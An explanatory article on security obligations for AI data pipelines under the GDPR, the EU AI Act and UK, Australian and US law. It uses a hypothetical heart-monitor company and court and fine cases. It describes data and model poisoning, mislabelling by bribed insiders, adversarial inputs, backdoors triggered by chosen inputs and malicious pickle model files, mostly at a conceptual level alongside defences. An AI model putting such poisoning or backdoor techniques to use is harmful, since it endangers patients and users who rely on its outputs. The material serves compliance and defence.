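# Security obligations for AI data pipelines: poisoning, tampering, insiders and connected devices

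## What an AI data pipeline is, and what the law means by keeping data secure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires almost anyone who handles personal data in the European Union to keep it secure. It covers a clinic's paper files as well as a cloud database. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, or a heart rate filed under a serial number that someone can trace back to the patient.

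The duty does not mention AI, but AI changes what can go wrong. An ordinary database stores and returns records, whereas an AI system learns from them, so a change to one person's data can alter how the system treats somebody else. More parties also tend to handle the data, often in more than one country. An AI data pipeline is the chain of steps by which an organisation collects, labels and stores data, trains a model on it, feeds it to the running system and logs the results.

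A hypothetical maker of heart monitors has devices in 40,000 homes. Each one records the electrical trace of the wearer's heart and sends it to a rented cloud service. A contractor abroad labels the traces. The company downloads a ready-made model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) using the labelled traces. Once deployed, the model analyses incoming readings, retrieves the patient's notes, which clinics supply, and drafts a warning for a nurse when something looks wrong. Even in this ordinary setup, the patients' safety and privacy depend on the company, the cloud host, the labelling contractor, the clinics and the model's publisher.

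### The stages of the pipeline, and who holds the data

There is no single official list of stages in an AI data pipeline. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, commissioned a report on large language models, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), that lists eight phases from design to retirement. The Australian government's cyber security centre, the ASD's ACSC (2025), lists six in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies. Neither list treats labelling or retrieval as a separate stage, though those steps can give new people or software access to the data. Separating them gives nine stages: collection, labelling, storage, training, fine-tuning, deployment, retrieval, logging and feedback.

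Data for a language model usually comes from web crawls, public repositories, a company's own files and partners' datasets. The heart-monitor company collects readings from devices in people's bedrooms, and each reading crosses a home network that the company does not run before it reaches the cloud. Under the guidance from ASD's ACSC, an organisation that acquires data must protect it against insiders as well as outside intruders from the moment of ingestion. The duty under the GDPR arguably starts earlier, because the definition of "processing" includes collection and the company chose how the monitors collect data.

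Labelling means attaching to each record the answer the model should learn to give. The contractor's reviewers look at a short trace and mark it as a normal rhythm, an irregular one, or too noisy to read. During this stage the contractor's staff hold the data, or at least see it on their screens. The labels need protecting too. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, points out in *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* that annotations can include personal data. For example, the label "irregular rhythm" on a patient's trace is health information that may not have existed anywhere before.

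Between the other stages, the data is stored in live databases, training sets, test sets and backups, usually on disks owned by a cloud provider. Most security problems may arise in storage. *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, published by PPC Land, reports the regulator's view that, for now, problems are less likely to come from the model than from the parts around it, including communication links, interfaces and backup copies.

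Training turns the stored examples into a model. Software runs an example through the model, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. An organisation that trains its own model from scratch keeps control of both the data and the model, but needs a lot of computing power and expertise. It also has the model itself to protect. Models can memorise parts of their training data, which is why the CNIL advises that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data. A stolen copy of the weights may contain some of the patients' data.

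Many companies skip that expense and fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained. Who holds the data then depends on how they get the model, and the EDPB report distinguishes the main arrangements. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send their data there to fine-tune it. A customer that downloads a model can fine-tune it on machines of its choosing. The heart-monitor company downloaded its model, so its readings stay with the company and its cloud host, and the model's publisher never sees them. But the company did not produce the weights it started from and may not know their history.

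In another arrangement, federated learning, each monitor would keep its readings, train a local copy of the model, and send only the resulting updates to a central server. The company would then hold far less patient data but depend far more on 40,000 devices working as intended.

In deployment, the finished model runs on live data. Because the company has its own copy of the model, new readings stay where they are, whereas a hosted model would send them all through the provider's systems. Somebody has to test the model before deployment and after each update. Testers often want real records, so the test set needs the same care as the rest of the data.

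Retrieval happens while the system is running. Before it answers, the model searches and reads from a collection of documents called a retrieval store. Here the store contains the patient notes, which the clinics write and the company holds as copies. The notes are easy to overlook in a review of "training data" because the model may never have trained on them. They still shape the output, and an edit to a note can take effect the next time the system looks the patient up, without retraining.

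Logging records what went into the system and what came out. Operators keep logs to find faults, and the provider of a hosted model may keep its own. The logs for the heart monitors would contain readings, extracts from notes and drafted warnings, so they would amount to a second medical record, which no clinician intended to create.

The EDPB report notes that a provider may add logged queries and responses to a later training set, often after filtering or anonymising them. In the example, nurses mark a warning as useful or as a false alarm, and the company adds those marks to the next round of fine-tuning. Anyone who can press the button can therefore influence the model. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies conclude that user feedback needs the same security standards as training data. That seems right, though a company may well not think to protect a "false alarm" button to that standard.

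### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists use three properties to describe what they are protecting. The definitions below follow the EDPB's *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in Almada's training textbook for data protection officers and others, *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection*.

Confidentiality means that people without authorisation cannot access the data. The heart-monitor company loses confidentiality if a stranger can query the model and get back a real patient's trace.

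Integrity means that nobody wrongly alters the data, whether maliciously or by accident, and that it stays reliable for its intended use. If someone relabels a few hundred dangerous rhythms as normal, the training set loses its integrity even if every trace stays secret.

Availability means authorised users can reach the data and the system when they need them. A cloud outage that stops the model from receiving readings overnight is an availability failure, even if no data leaks or changes.

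Public discussion of data security is mostly about leaks, which are failures of confidentiality. For AI, integrity deserves at least as much attention, because a model learns its decision rules from data, and anyone who can change the data can influence those rules. The properties can also conflict. An extra backup, for example, improves availability but creates another copy that a thief could steal.

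### Controller and processor

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a separate body that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), these roles depend more on the facts than on the titles a contract gives the parties. A processor must follow the controller's instructions but may settle practical details itself. A controller does not need access to the data, so a company cannot avoid the role by giving up access.

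The heart-monitor company is the controller because it decided to collect readings to spot irregular rhythms, and chose these monitors and this model to do it. It stays the controller even if no employee ever opens a trace. The cloud host and the labelling contractor are processors. If the contractor used the traces to build its own product, it would become a controller for that use because it would be choosing the purpose. The GDPR treats two bodies that decide together on purposes and means as joint controllers.

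The clinics are controllers of their own records. In practice, their role for the notes that the model reads would depend on who decided why and how those notes are processed. In the example, the clinics supply copies for the company's own monitoring service, so the company is the controller of the copies.

An employee who works on the data is normally neither a controller nor a processor, because the organisation holds the role and the employee acts under its authority. The publisher of the downloaded model is not a processor either, since it never receives the patients' data. It may have GDPR duties towards people whose data it used for its own training, but it has none towards the heart patients. The company therefore depends on the publisher to be careful, but does not have the same legal power over the publisher as it has over its contractor.

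### The security principle

Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR sets out the security principle for personal data. Organisations must keep personal data appropriately secure whenever they process it. They have to guard it against anyone who processes it without authority or unlawfully, and against accidents that lose, destroy or damage it. They must use "appropriate technical or organisational measures", so staff training and access rules count alongside encryption. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does.

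The GDPR calls this principle "integrity and confidentiality". The label omits availability, but the principle covers loss and destruction, which are failures of availability. Its wording also leaves out alteration, which matters most for AI. Alteration is still covered when it is unauthorised, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes "adaptation or alteration". An intruder who edits a stored heart trace is therefore carrying out unauthorised processing, even without copying anything. The controller must also guard against accidents, such as an engineer wiping the only copy of the training set by mistake.

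How much security is "appropriate" depends on the risk. One body of rules covers that question, and another covers when a failure becomes a personal data breach that the controller must report.

The GDPR is under revision. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on simplifying the EU's data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That definition determines where the security principle applies, because the principle protects only personal data.

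### Accuracy and product cybersecurity

The security principle is different from the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. Under the accuracy principle, the controller must also take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is wrong for its purpose. If an electrode slips and the monitor records a flat line, the data is inaccurate but nobody has breached security. Security can also fail while the data remains accurate, as when a thief copies 40,000 correct traces.

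The duties overlap when somebody falsifies a record. They can also overlap in labelling. A reviewer who misreads a trace and a reviewer who takes a bribe to mislabel it may leave the same wrong label, and the company has to correct it in either case. But only the bribe points to a weakness in the company's security, which correcting individual labels will not fix.

Product cybersecurity is the ability of a device or piece of software to resist attack, whether or not it holds personal data. The clearest example of a law on this is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act places its duties chiefly on manufacturers and requires products to protect the integrity of data, "personal or other", and of commands, programs and configuration. A monitor with a known exploitable flaw falls short of that standard even before it leaves the warehouse,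 but the flaw raises no issue under the GDPR at that stage because the monitor has not recorded anyone.

The product rules that apply can depend on how the law classifies the device. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation, which has its own requirements. The Act does cover a heart monitor sold as a wellness wearable outside the medical rules, and classes it as an "important product" that faces stricter checks. The AI Act adds cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems. The company's GDPR duty to its patients applies under all of these classifications.

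### Where an attack could enter

The heart-monitor pipeline has openings at every stage. The table sorts them by route of attack.

| Route of attack | What it means | Where it could enter the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Placing or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | False readings from a monitor, labels at the contractor, the stored training set, nurses' feedback |
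| Model poisoning | Corrupting the model itself, through its weights, its updates or a ready-made component | The downloaded model, the company's stored weights, model updates if it adopted federated learning |
| Data tampering | Changing data without authorisation anywhere in the pipeline, including data that a finished system reads | Live readings on their way to the cloud, patient notes in the retrieval store, logs |
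| Insiders | People with legitimate access who misuse it or make a mistake with it | The company's engineers, the cloud host's administrators, the contractor's reviewers, clinic staff |
| Insecure devices | Connected equipment whose weaknesses let an outsider in | The monitors, and the home networks they share with other equipment |

These routes overlap, partly because "poisoning" and "tampering" describe what an attacker corrupts, while "insider" and "insecure device" describe how the attacker got in. A reviewer at the contractor who changes stored labels is an insider tampering with data, and once the company trains on those labels, it also has a poisoned model. The controller in one country, the processor in another and the patients in their 40,000 homes may each see only part of what happened.

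## How much security the general duty requires

Article 32 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires controllers and processors to provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The GDPR does not list products or settings that every organisation must install. Article 32 gives four examples of measures, which apply only "as appropriate": pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and encryption; keeping systems confidential, intact, available and resilient; restoring access to data promptly after an incident; and regularly testing whether the measures work. The same rule therefore covers a physiotherapist's appointment book and the heart traces of 40,000 patients, though the two may need very different protection.

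### The factors in Article 32

Risk comes first, and it depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Article 32 covers risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", so the company's own losses don't count. If someone relabels 400 dangerous rhythms as normal, the company might lose nothing for a year, even though its model has learned not to flag a pattern that can kill. The severity is easy to judge here, but the likelihood is harder. The company would have to estimate it from how many people can change a label, whether any of them would gain by it, and how long a change could go unnoticed.

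The phrase "natural persons" also covers people whose records the attacker never touched, such as a patient who joins the service next year and relies on a model trained on the altered labels.

Article 32(2) lists the dangers to consider: accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure and access. Unlike the security principle, it explicitly includes alteration, so it is not enough for a controller to assess only the risk of leaks.

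The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing then raise or lower the standard. Heart traces are by nature health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most data. The CNIL similarly says that disclosing bank details does more damage than disclosing a postcode. The scope is large, since the monitors record continuously in 40,000 homes. The context is also difficult, because it involves a contractor abroad, a downloaded model and nurses who may have little time to question a warning. The CNIL says that unverified components and users' lack of technical experience raise the risk.

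Purpose can affect integrity and confidentiality differently. Suppose the company used the same traces to produce a sleep score for a wellness app. A wrong sleep score does little harm, so the company could reasonably spend less on protecting the labels. But a stolen trace would still reveal just as much about the patient, so the company could not relax its protection against theft.

The GDPR does not define "state of the art". In ordinary use it means the good methods available at the time, so a measure that was adequate at launch can become inadequate without changing. The company has to take the state of the art into account, but it does not have to buy whatever is newest. Encrypting readings on their way to the cloud is long-established practice, and the company would struggle to justify leaving it out. Homomorphic encryption would let the company train a neural network on data that stays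 encrypted throughout, but the CNIL describes the technique as still under study and computationally demanding, and recommends following its development.

Cost is a legitimate reason to reject a particular measure, but a weaker reason to do nothing. Suppose the contractor labels 200,000 traces at €0.50 each, and 400 of the labels are the altered ones. Having a second reviewer label everything again would cost another €100,000. Checking a random 5% would cost €5,000 and should turn up about 20 of the altered labels. But if honest reviewers disagree about one trace in 20, the check would also produce around 500 innocent disagreements, and nobody would have a reason to single out the 20 altered labels.

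A better check would cover the traces that the contractor labelled normal but the previous version of the model flagged as dangerous. If there are 3,000 such traces, a second opinion on all of them costs €1,500 and should catch most of the altered labels, provided the previous model was sound. The company could fairly refuse the €100,000 option, but it would have trouble refusing this one. The figures are invented, but they show why "it costs too much" is rarely a complete answer.

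Finally, Article 32(1)(d) calls for a process for regularly testing whether the security measures are effective. A test might check whether a backup restores, whether a former reviewer's login still works, or whether anyone receives an alert on a Saturday night. The company could also slip traces with known answers into the contractor's queue and check whether quality control notices the wrong labels. Testing the model's accuracy does not satisfy the requirement, because a model can score well on ordinary test data and still contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Article 32 sets no testing interval, but if the company fine-tunes a model every month, a yearly test would leave eleven updates unexamined.

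### What a successful attack proves

Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published the personal data of more than six million people online. One of those people sued for compensation, saying she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the breach was enough to show that the agency's security had been inadequate. The Court of Justice answered in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. A note in the European Data Protection Law Review, *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), calls it the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements.

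The Court held that a breach does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires controllers to show that their measures are appropriate, and that requirement would be pointless if every successful attack proved that they were not. The duty is to reduce the risk of breaches, and no controller can prevent all of them.

This is of limited help to controllers because the Court also placed the burden of proof on them. When a person whose data leaked claims compensation, the controller must show that its security was appropriate. National courts must first identify the risks and their possible consequences, then decide whether the measures suited them. They must look at what the controller did, how it applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy that nobody followed does little to help the controller.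 An expert's report is not always necessary or always enough. Even when hackers caused the breach, the controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

Six weeks later the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same reasoning to a much smaller mishap in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024), case C-687/21. A man had bought a household appliance on credit from a German shop. Another customer jumped the queue at the collection counter, and staff handed him the appliance along with paperwork showing the buyer's income, employer and bank details. An employee got everything back within half an hour. The Court said that such a mistake may come from careless organisation, so it can indicate that the shop's security measures were inappropriate, but it is not sufficient proof. The national court has to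 consider all the evidence the shop offers in its defence.

Under the two judgments, a well-founded fear of misuse can also count as damage and qualify for compensation, but a purely hypothetical risk cannot, such as when it is established that nobody read the papers before the shop recovered them.

Both cases concerned disclosure rather than alteration. Their reasoning should apply to alteration too, because Article 32(2) lists both. In practice, though, a company may find the burden of proof harder to meet when its data has been altered. Thieves often leave traces of a large download or offer the data for sale, whereas a changed label looks like any other. Version histories and access records therefore serve as evidence as well as security measures. If the heart-monitor company cannot produce the training set as it stood in March, or say who could edit it, it will struggle to show that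 its protection was appropriate, even if the protection was good.

A patient would also find it hard to succeed with a claim, because both rulings still require actual damage caused by the infringement. A patient who received no warning would have to trace the missing warning to a set of labels used in a training run months earlier, and the model might have missed the rhythm anyway.

### What regulators ask of AI developers

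Courts judge security measures after the event, while regulators have given more specific guidance in advance. The most detailed comes from the CNIL, whose January 2026 sheet covers the development of AI systems, including fine-tuning.

It recommends checking how reliable the sources of training data and labels are. The checks should continue after collection whenever the data may change, for instance when it comes from sensors that wear out. For the heart-monitor company, that means checking the monitors and the contractor for as long as they supply data, not only before signing the contract.

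Dataset versioning means recording every change to a dataset and which version each model was trained on. If the company discovers in June that a reviewer took bribes in February, it can identify the models trained on his labels and go back to an earlier version of the dataset. Without this record, it may have to discard everything or guess what was affected.

An integrity check looks for unauthorised changes. One common method is hashing, in which software computes a short fingerprint from a file. Almost any later change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Hashing takes little computing power and works well, but it detects only changes made after the fingerprint was computed. If the labels were already wrong, the fingerprint will still match. This is why the CNIL recommends examining the quality of the data as well.

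Some formats for storing models, such as Python's "pickle" files, can contain instructions that a computer carries out when it opens the file. A downloaded model in that format can therefore compromise the computer before analysing any heartbeats. The CNIL recommends alternatives such as safetensors, which holds the model's numbers and a description of them but no instructions to run. This protects the computer, but it doesn't show whether the numbers themselves are trustworthy.

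The CNIL also advises logging who reads, changes, adds or deletes data, and analysing those logs automatically in real time or, failing that, at regular intervals. Companies could most easily skip the analysis, but without it the logs will not stop anyone from misusing the data, although they may help investigators afterwards.

The CNIL calls all these measures indicative and lets the controller decide which ones its risks require. A developer could leave one out without automatically breaking the law, but after the Bulgarian case it should expect to explain why.

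The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, with the same wording in Article 32. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes a toolkit for auditing AI systems. One part of the toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, tells organisations to assess risks specific to AI models, such as data poisoning, data leakage and model theft. It warns that organisations risk non-compliance with Article 32 if they don't make a full assessment before launch.

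The toolkit separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider". The first group includes the assessment of poisoning, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), code review by someone other than the author, and a development environment kept apart from the rest of the network. Staff should have access to datasets only if they need it, and lose it promptly when they leave. Paying outsiders to report flaws is one of the options to consider.

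The ICO says unauthorised changes to datasets may breach Article 5(1)(a) (lawfulness, fairness and transparency) and Article 5(1)(d) (accuracy). It does not mention the security principle at that point, but Article 32(2), on security of processing, expressly covers alteration. A company should therefore not leave a falsified trace to its data-quality team alone.

### Reasonable steps in Victoria and unfairness in the United States

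Other legal systems also avoid fixed lists. In the Australian state of Victoria, Information Privacy Principle 4.1 requires public sector organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss, and unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. According to OVIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the state's information commissioner, what is reasonable for an AI system depends on factors such as the sensitivity of the information, the likely impact of a security breach and the harm to the individual.

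That is close to Article 32, and under it a Victorian public hospital would probably take much the same measures as the heart-monitor company. The text includes "modification", which covers poisoning someone's records. The Victorian wording contains no reference to the state of the art or a duty to test, although the hospital could hardly know that its steps were reasonable if it never checked them. Some Victorian bodies must also follow the state's separate data security standards, which OVIC suggests as a guide to what is reasonable.

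The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Since the mid-2000s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases over weak data security under its power to stop unfair business practices. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

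An FTC case depends on injury, whereas Article 32 concerns the security measures themselves. Suppose the heart-monitor company lets anyone at the contractor edit its labels, and an auditor notices before anybody has abused that access. An EU regulator could find an infringement on those facts. The FTC would need to show that substantial injury was at least likely. It could probably do so for a heart monitor, and patients cannot avoid a danger in a training set they will never see. The argument would be much weaker for the sleep score, even if its labels were open to the same access.

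The two laws also treat cost differently. Article 32 mentions it directly, while under the American test a company would argue that omitting a security measure kept the product cheap or available, and that this benefit outweighed the injury. If the case goes to trial, the FTC must prove that the practice was unfair, whereas when the patient sues under the GDPR, the company must prove that its security was appropriate.

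### What the fines punished

Guidance describes good practice, and fines give some idea of how far below it an organisation must fall before a regulator acts. The ICO's two best-known security decisions of 2025 were about very basic failures.

The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) describes an attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include pension administration. On 22 March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert went off within ten minutes. Capita's target for responding was one hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the device. By then the attacker was moving through the network. The attacker went on to copy nearly a terabyte of data before locking staff out with ransomware. The data concerned 6.6 million people and in some cases included criminal records.

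Besides responding slowly, Capita lacked tiered administrator accounts, which would have stopped an intruder who captured one account from using it to reach more important ones. Its own checks had found this weakness at least three times. Capita tested whether intruders could break into some systems holding millions of records only when those systems were new, and teams that found problems did not share them across the business. Its security centre was also understaffed.

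The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) dates Capita's failure to control administrator accounts and movement within its network from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply and almost five years before the attack. Capita was breaking the law throughout that time, although nothing had happened to its data. This fits the Court of Justice's approach, in which an attack exposes poor security but is not itself the infringement. A company with a badly protected training set can therefore be in breach even if it has never had an incident.

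The ICO first proposed a fine of £45 million. Capita then admitted the infringements and settled. The ICO fined the parent company £8 million as a controller and the pensions subsidiary £6 million as a processor, which shows that a processor can face a large penalty of its own.

The second decision concerned 23andMe, a company that analyses customers' DNA. Between April and September 2023, a hacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on 23andMe accounts, a method known as credential stuffing. The ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025) puts the number of UK residents affected at 155,592. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) puts the worldwide figure at around 10 million people, exposed through only about 14,601 accounts. So few accounts exposed so many people because the site showed customers information about their genetic relatives.

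Another firm, EM Law (2025), reports that the ICO found weak password controls, no compulsory multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), inadequate monitoring and poor preparation for known threats. According to the ICO, the company did not begin a full investigation until October 2023, when an employee saw the stolen data advertised on Reddit.

None of these failings involved an AI model, but each has a counterpart in the heart-monitor pipeline. A labelling platform that protects each reviewer's account with only a password is open to the method used against 23andMe. A retrieval store that lets any clinic's login search every patient's notes would multiply the damage in the same way. Two decisions are a small sample, and regulators can only punish what they learn about, so large thefts are more likely to be punished than quiet alterations. Still,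 a company that wants to avoid a fine should probably fix its logins and alerts before it buys a tool for detecting poisoned data.

### Whether the state of the art includes defences against poisoning

The harder case is a company that has secure logins and timely alerts but no specific defences against poisoning. Whether it meets Article 32 depends largely on whether such defences are already part of the state of the art.

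There is a decent argument that the general duty requires defences against data poisoning. The ICO expects developers to assess the risk of poisoning, and the CNIL recommends regular integrity checks with poisoning attempts in mind. The methods are not new. *AI System Security* (Vallet, 2022), an article from the CNIL's laboratory, states that "the state of the art offers several methods" of protection. One, from 2008, measures how each piece of training data affects the model's accuracy and rejects any that makes it worse. Another has a person label selected examples during training. A company unaware of all this in late 2026 has not been following security practice, which the ICO, in its general guidance on AI, tells organisations to monitor actively and take into account.

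The opposing argument, which draws on the same documents, is that identifying a risk does not mean a reliable defence against it exists. The ICO's general guidance also describes common practice for handling personal data securely in AI engineering as still under development. Vallet uses "state of the art" to describe research, and a method can be well known to researchers long before a medical device company could sensibly rely on it. He adds that a further group of techniques, including added noise and training on deliberately misleading examples, has no formal guarantee against all such attacks. The 2008 method could also miss an attack that changes how the model treats one rare rhythm, because the model's overall accuracy might barely change.

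Sceptics can also cite the CNIL's view that problems are more likely in the ordinary software around the model. The ICO gives the example of a flaw that researchers found in January 2019 in NumPy, a popular programming library used in machine learning. The flaw could let an attacker run malicious code by disguising it as training data. The ICO also cites a study that found up to 887,000 lines of code and 137 external dependencies in the most popular machine-learning frameworks. A company with a limited budget might do more for its patients by keeping all that software up to date.

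This last point is weaker than it looks. The CNIL's own illustration compares a software flaw with membership inference, an attack used to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Membership inference threatens confidentiality, so the comparison provides little evidence of how likely poisoning is. Attackers can also use ordinary flaws to poison data. For example, someone who breaks into the storage to steal 40,000 traces could change the labels instead.

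A measure may still be required even if it cannot guarantee security. The Court of Justice held that controllers have to reduce risk but need not eliminate it, and many accepted measures sometimes fail. Virus scanning, for example, misses some viruses, but companies are still expected to use it.

The better view is that the answer depends on the defence. Versioning, fingerprints, restricted editing rights and a tested way to return to an earlier model are established, affordable and useful against other problems too. The same is true of a limit on how much data can come from one source, which Vallet recommends for keeping datasets balanced. With 200,000 traces from 40,000 monitors, the average device supplies five, so a cap of 20 would lose little data while limiting how much a single hijacked monitor could influence the model. A company handling heart data would find it very hard to justify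 omitting these measures.

Automated tools for detecting poisoned examples are not yet dependable enough that every developer must have one. A small company building the sleep score could reasonably decide not to use one, but the heart-monitor company should at least try one on its own data and record the results. If it then decides that the tool raises too many false alarms to be worth using, it has a reason that a court can examine.

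## Security rules written specifically for AI systems

Under the GDPR, each company must work out for itself whether its security has to cover data poisoning. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to address five threats, including data poisoning (Article 15(5)). This duty does not apply yet, and lawyers disagree about how much it will add to Article 32 of the GDPR.

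### Article 15(5), sentence by sentence

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full wording. The first sentence requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, output or performance. This covers an intruder who edits a patient's notes so that the heart-monitor model raises no alarm, but not a thief who copies 40,000 traces, because copying changes none of those things. "Third parties" suggests outsiders, so it is unclear whether a reviewer with his own login counts.

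A system can be "resilient" without being invulnerable. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each defence. They also note that the standard is higher for accidents. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own faults than over strangers. Read literally, this means the heart-monitor company must take slightly more care to prevent a false flat line caused by a slipped electrode than one faked by an intruder.

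The second sentence requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This wording is close to Article 32, but it doesn't mention cost or the state of the art. Article 8(1) of the Act does refer to the state of the art, as well as the system's intended purpose.

The third sentence lists the threats. Relabelling dangerous rhythms as normal would be data poisoning. Model poisoning here means manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", such as the model the company downloaded. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a trace with a faint added signal that a cardiologist would ignore but that makes the model miss an irregular rhythm. Confidentiality attacks are attempts to extract information about the training data or the model.

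The fifth item, "model flaws", is not an attack, and Nolte and colleagues found no established meaning for it in machine-learning research. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, whereas the other four threats can succeed against a model that works exactly as designed. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. To test for this, they propose imagining the same system with fixed, human-written rules in place of the model. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. Poisoned labels pass this test, because fixed rules don't learn from labels. An unencrypted link between the monitor and the cloud would be just as dangerous without the model, so it is not specific to AI.

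For these threats, providers need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. Suppose an intruder relabels 400 dangerous rhythms. Limiting who can edit labels helps prevent this, and comparing new labels with the previous model's output helps detect it. The company could respond by halting the training run and going back to an older model, then resolve the problem by restoring the correct labels and retraining. "Control for" is the vaguest of the five terms, but it probably means limiting the damage from attacks that get through, for example by having a nurse check a sample of the traces that the model classifies as normal.

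These obligations apply only "where appropriate". A company that does not use federated learning has no need to defend against poisoned updates from devices. It is less clear whether a company can also skip a defence because it is expensive or immature. Nolte and colleagues read the list as requiring a separate assessment of each component. On that reading, the heart-monitor company may decide against a particular measure, but it has to consider all four of its components: the training data, the downloaded model, the finished model and the incoming traces.

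### Who has to comply, and when

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the provider is the heart-monitor company, even though it did not build the original model. A clinic that used the system under its own authority would be a deployer, and would have to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions.

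A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and education. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, if the product needs assessment by an outside body. A monitor that warns of dangerous heart rhythms would very likely fall into the second group. The sleep score, sold as a wellness feature outside the medical rules, would probably not be high-risk.

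The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Even then, a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the company launches its monitor in 2027 and does not change the design, it could keep selling it after August 2028 without complying with Article 15. But the company fine-tunes its model every month, and the amended Act does not specify whether new weights in an otherwise identical system count as a significant design change. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

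For medical devices, the amendment allows the EU to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so the company also can't yet be sure how much of Article 15 will apply to it.

### What Article 10 requires of datasets

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also manage how it collects and labels the data, know where the data came from, and look for gaps and biases.

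Under Article 10, the company has to deal with 400 wrong labels whether they came from an attack or a tired labeller. The records that Article 10 requires would also help an investigator find out where each trace came from and who labelled it. Article 10 does not cover the retrieval store, because the clinics' notes are not training or test data. Article 15(5) applies if an intruder edits those notes.

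A related provision has stricter security rules than anything in Article 32. To find out whether its model misses more irregular rhythms in one ethnic group, the company may need data on patients' ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The new Article 4a permits the company to use this data as an exception, and only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. The company must then use state-of-the-art security, document who has access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. No other party may have access, which appears to rule out the labelling contractor. It is less clear whether this also rules out the cloud host.

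### The most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 55 covers only those that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. They must also test the model by attacking it.

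A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) lists leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. It does not name poisoning, but Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the threats in Article 15. They also consider whether "adequate" is a lower standard than "appropriate". The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions use a single word for both, so the difference may be an accident of English drafting.

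A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures on misuse and cybersecurity. Providers may rely on the code to show how they meet their duties, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

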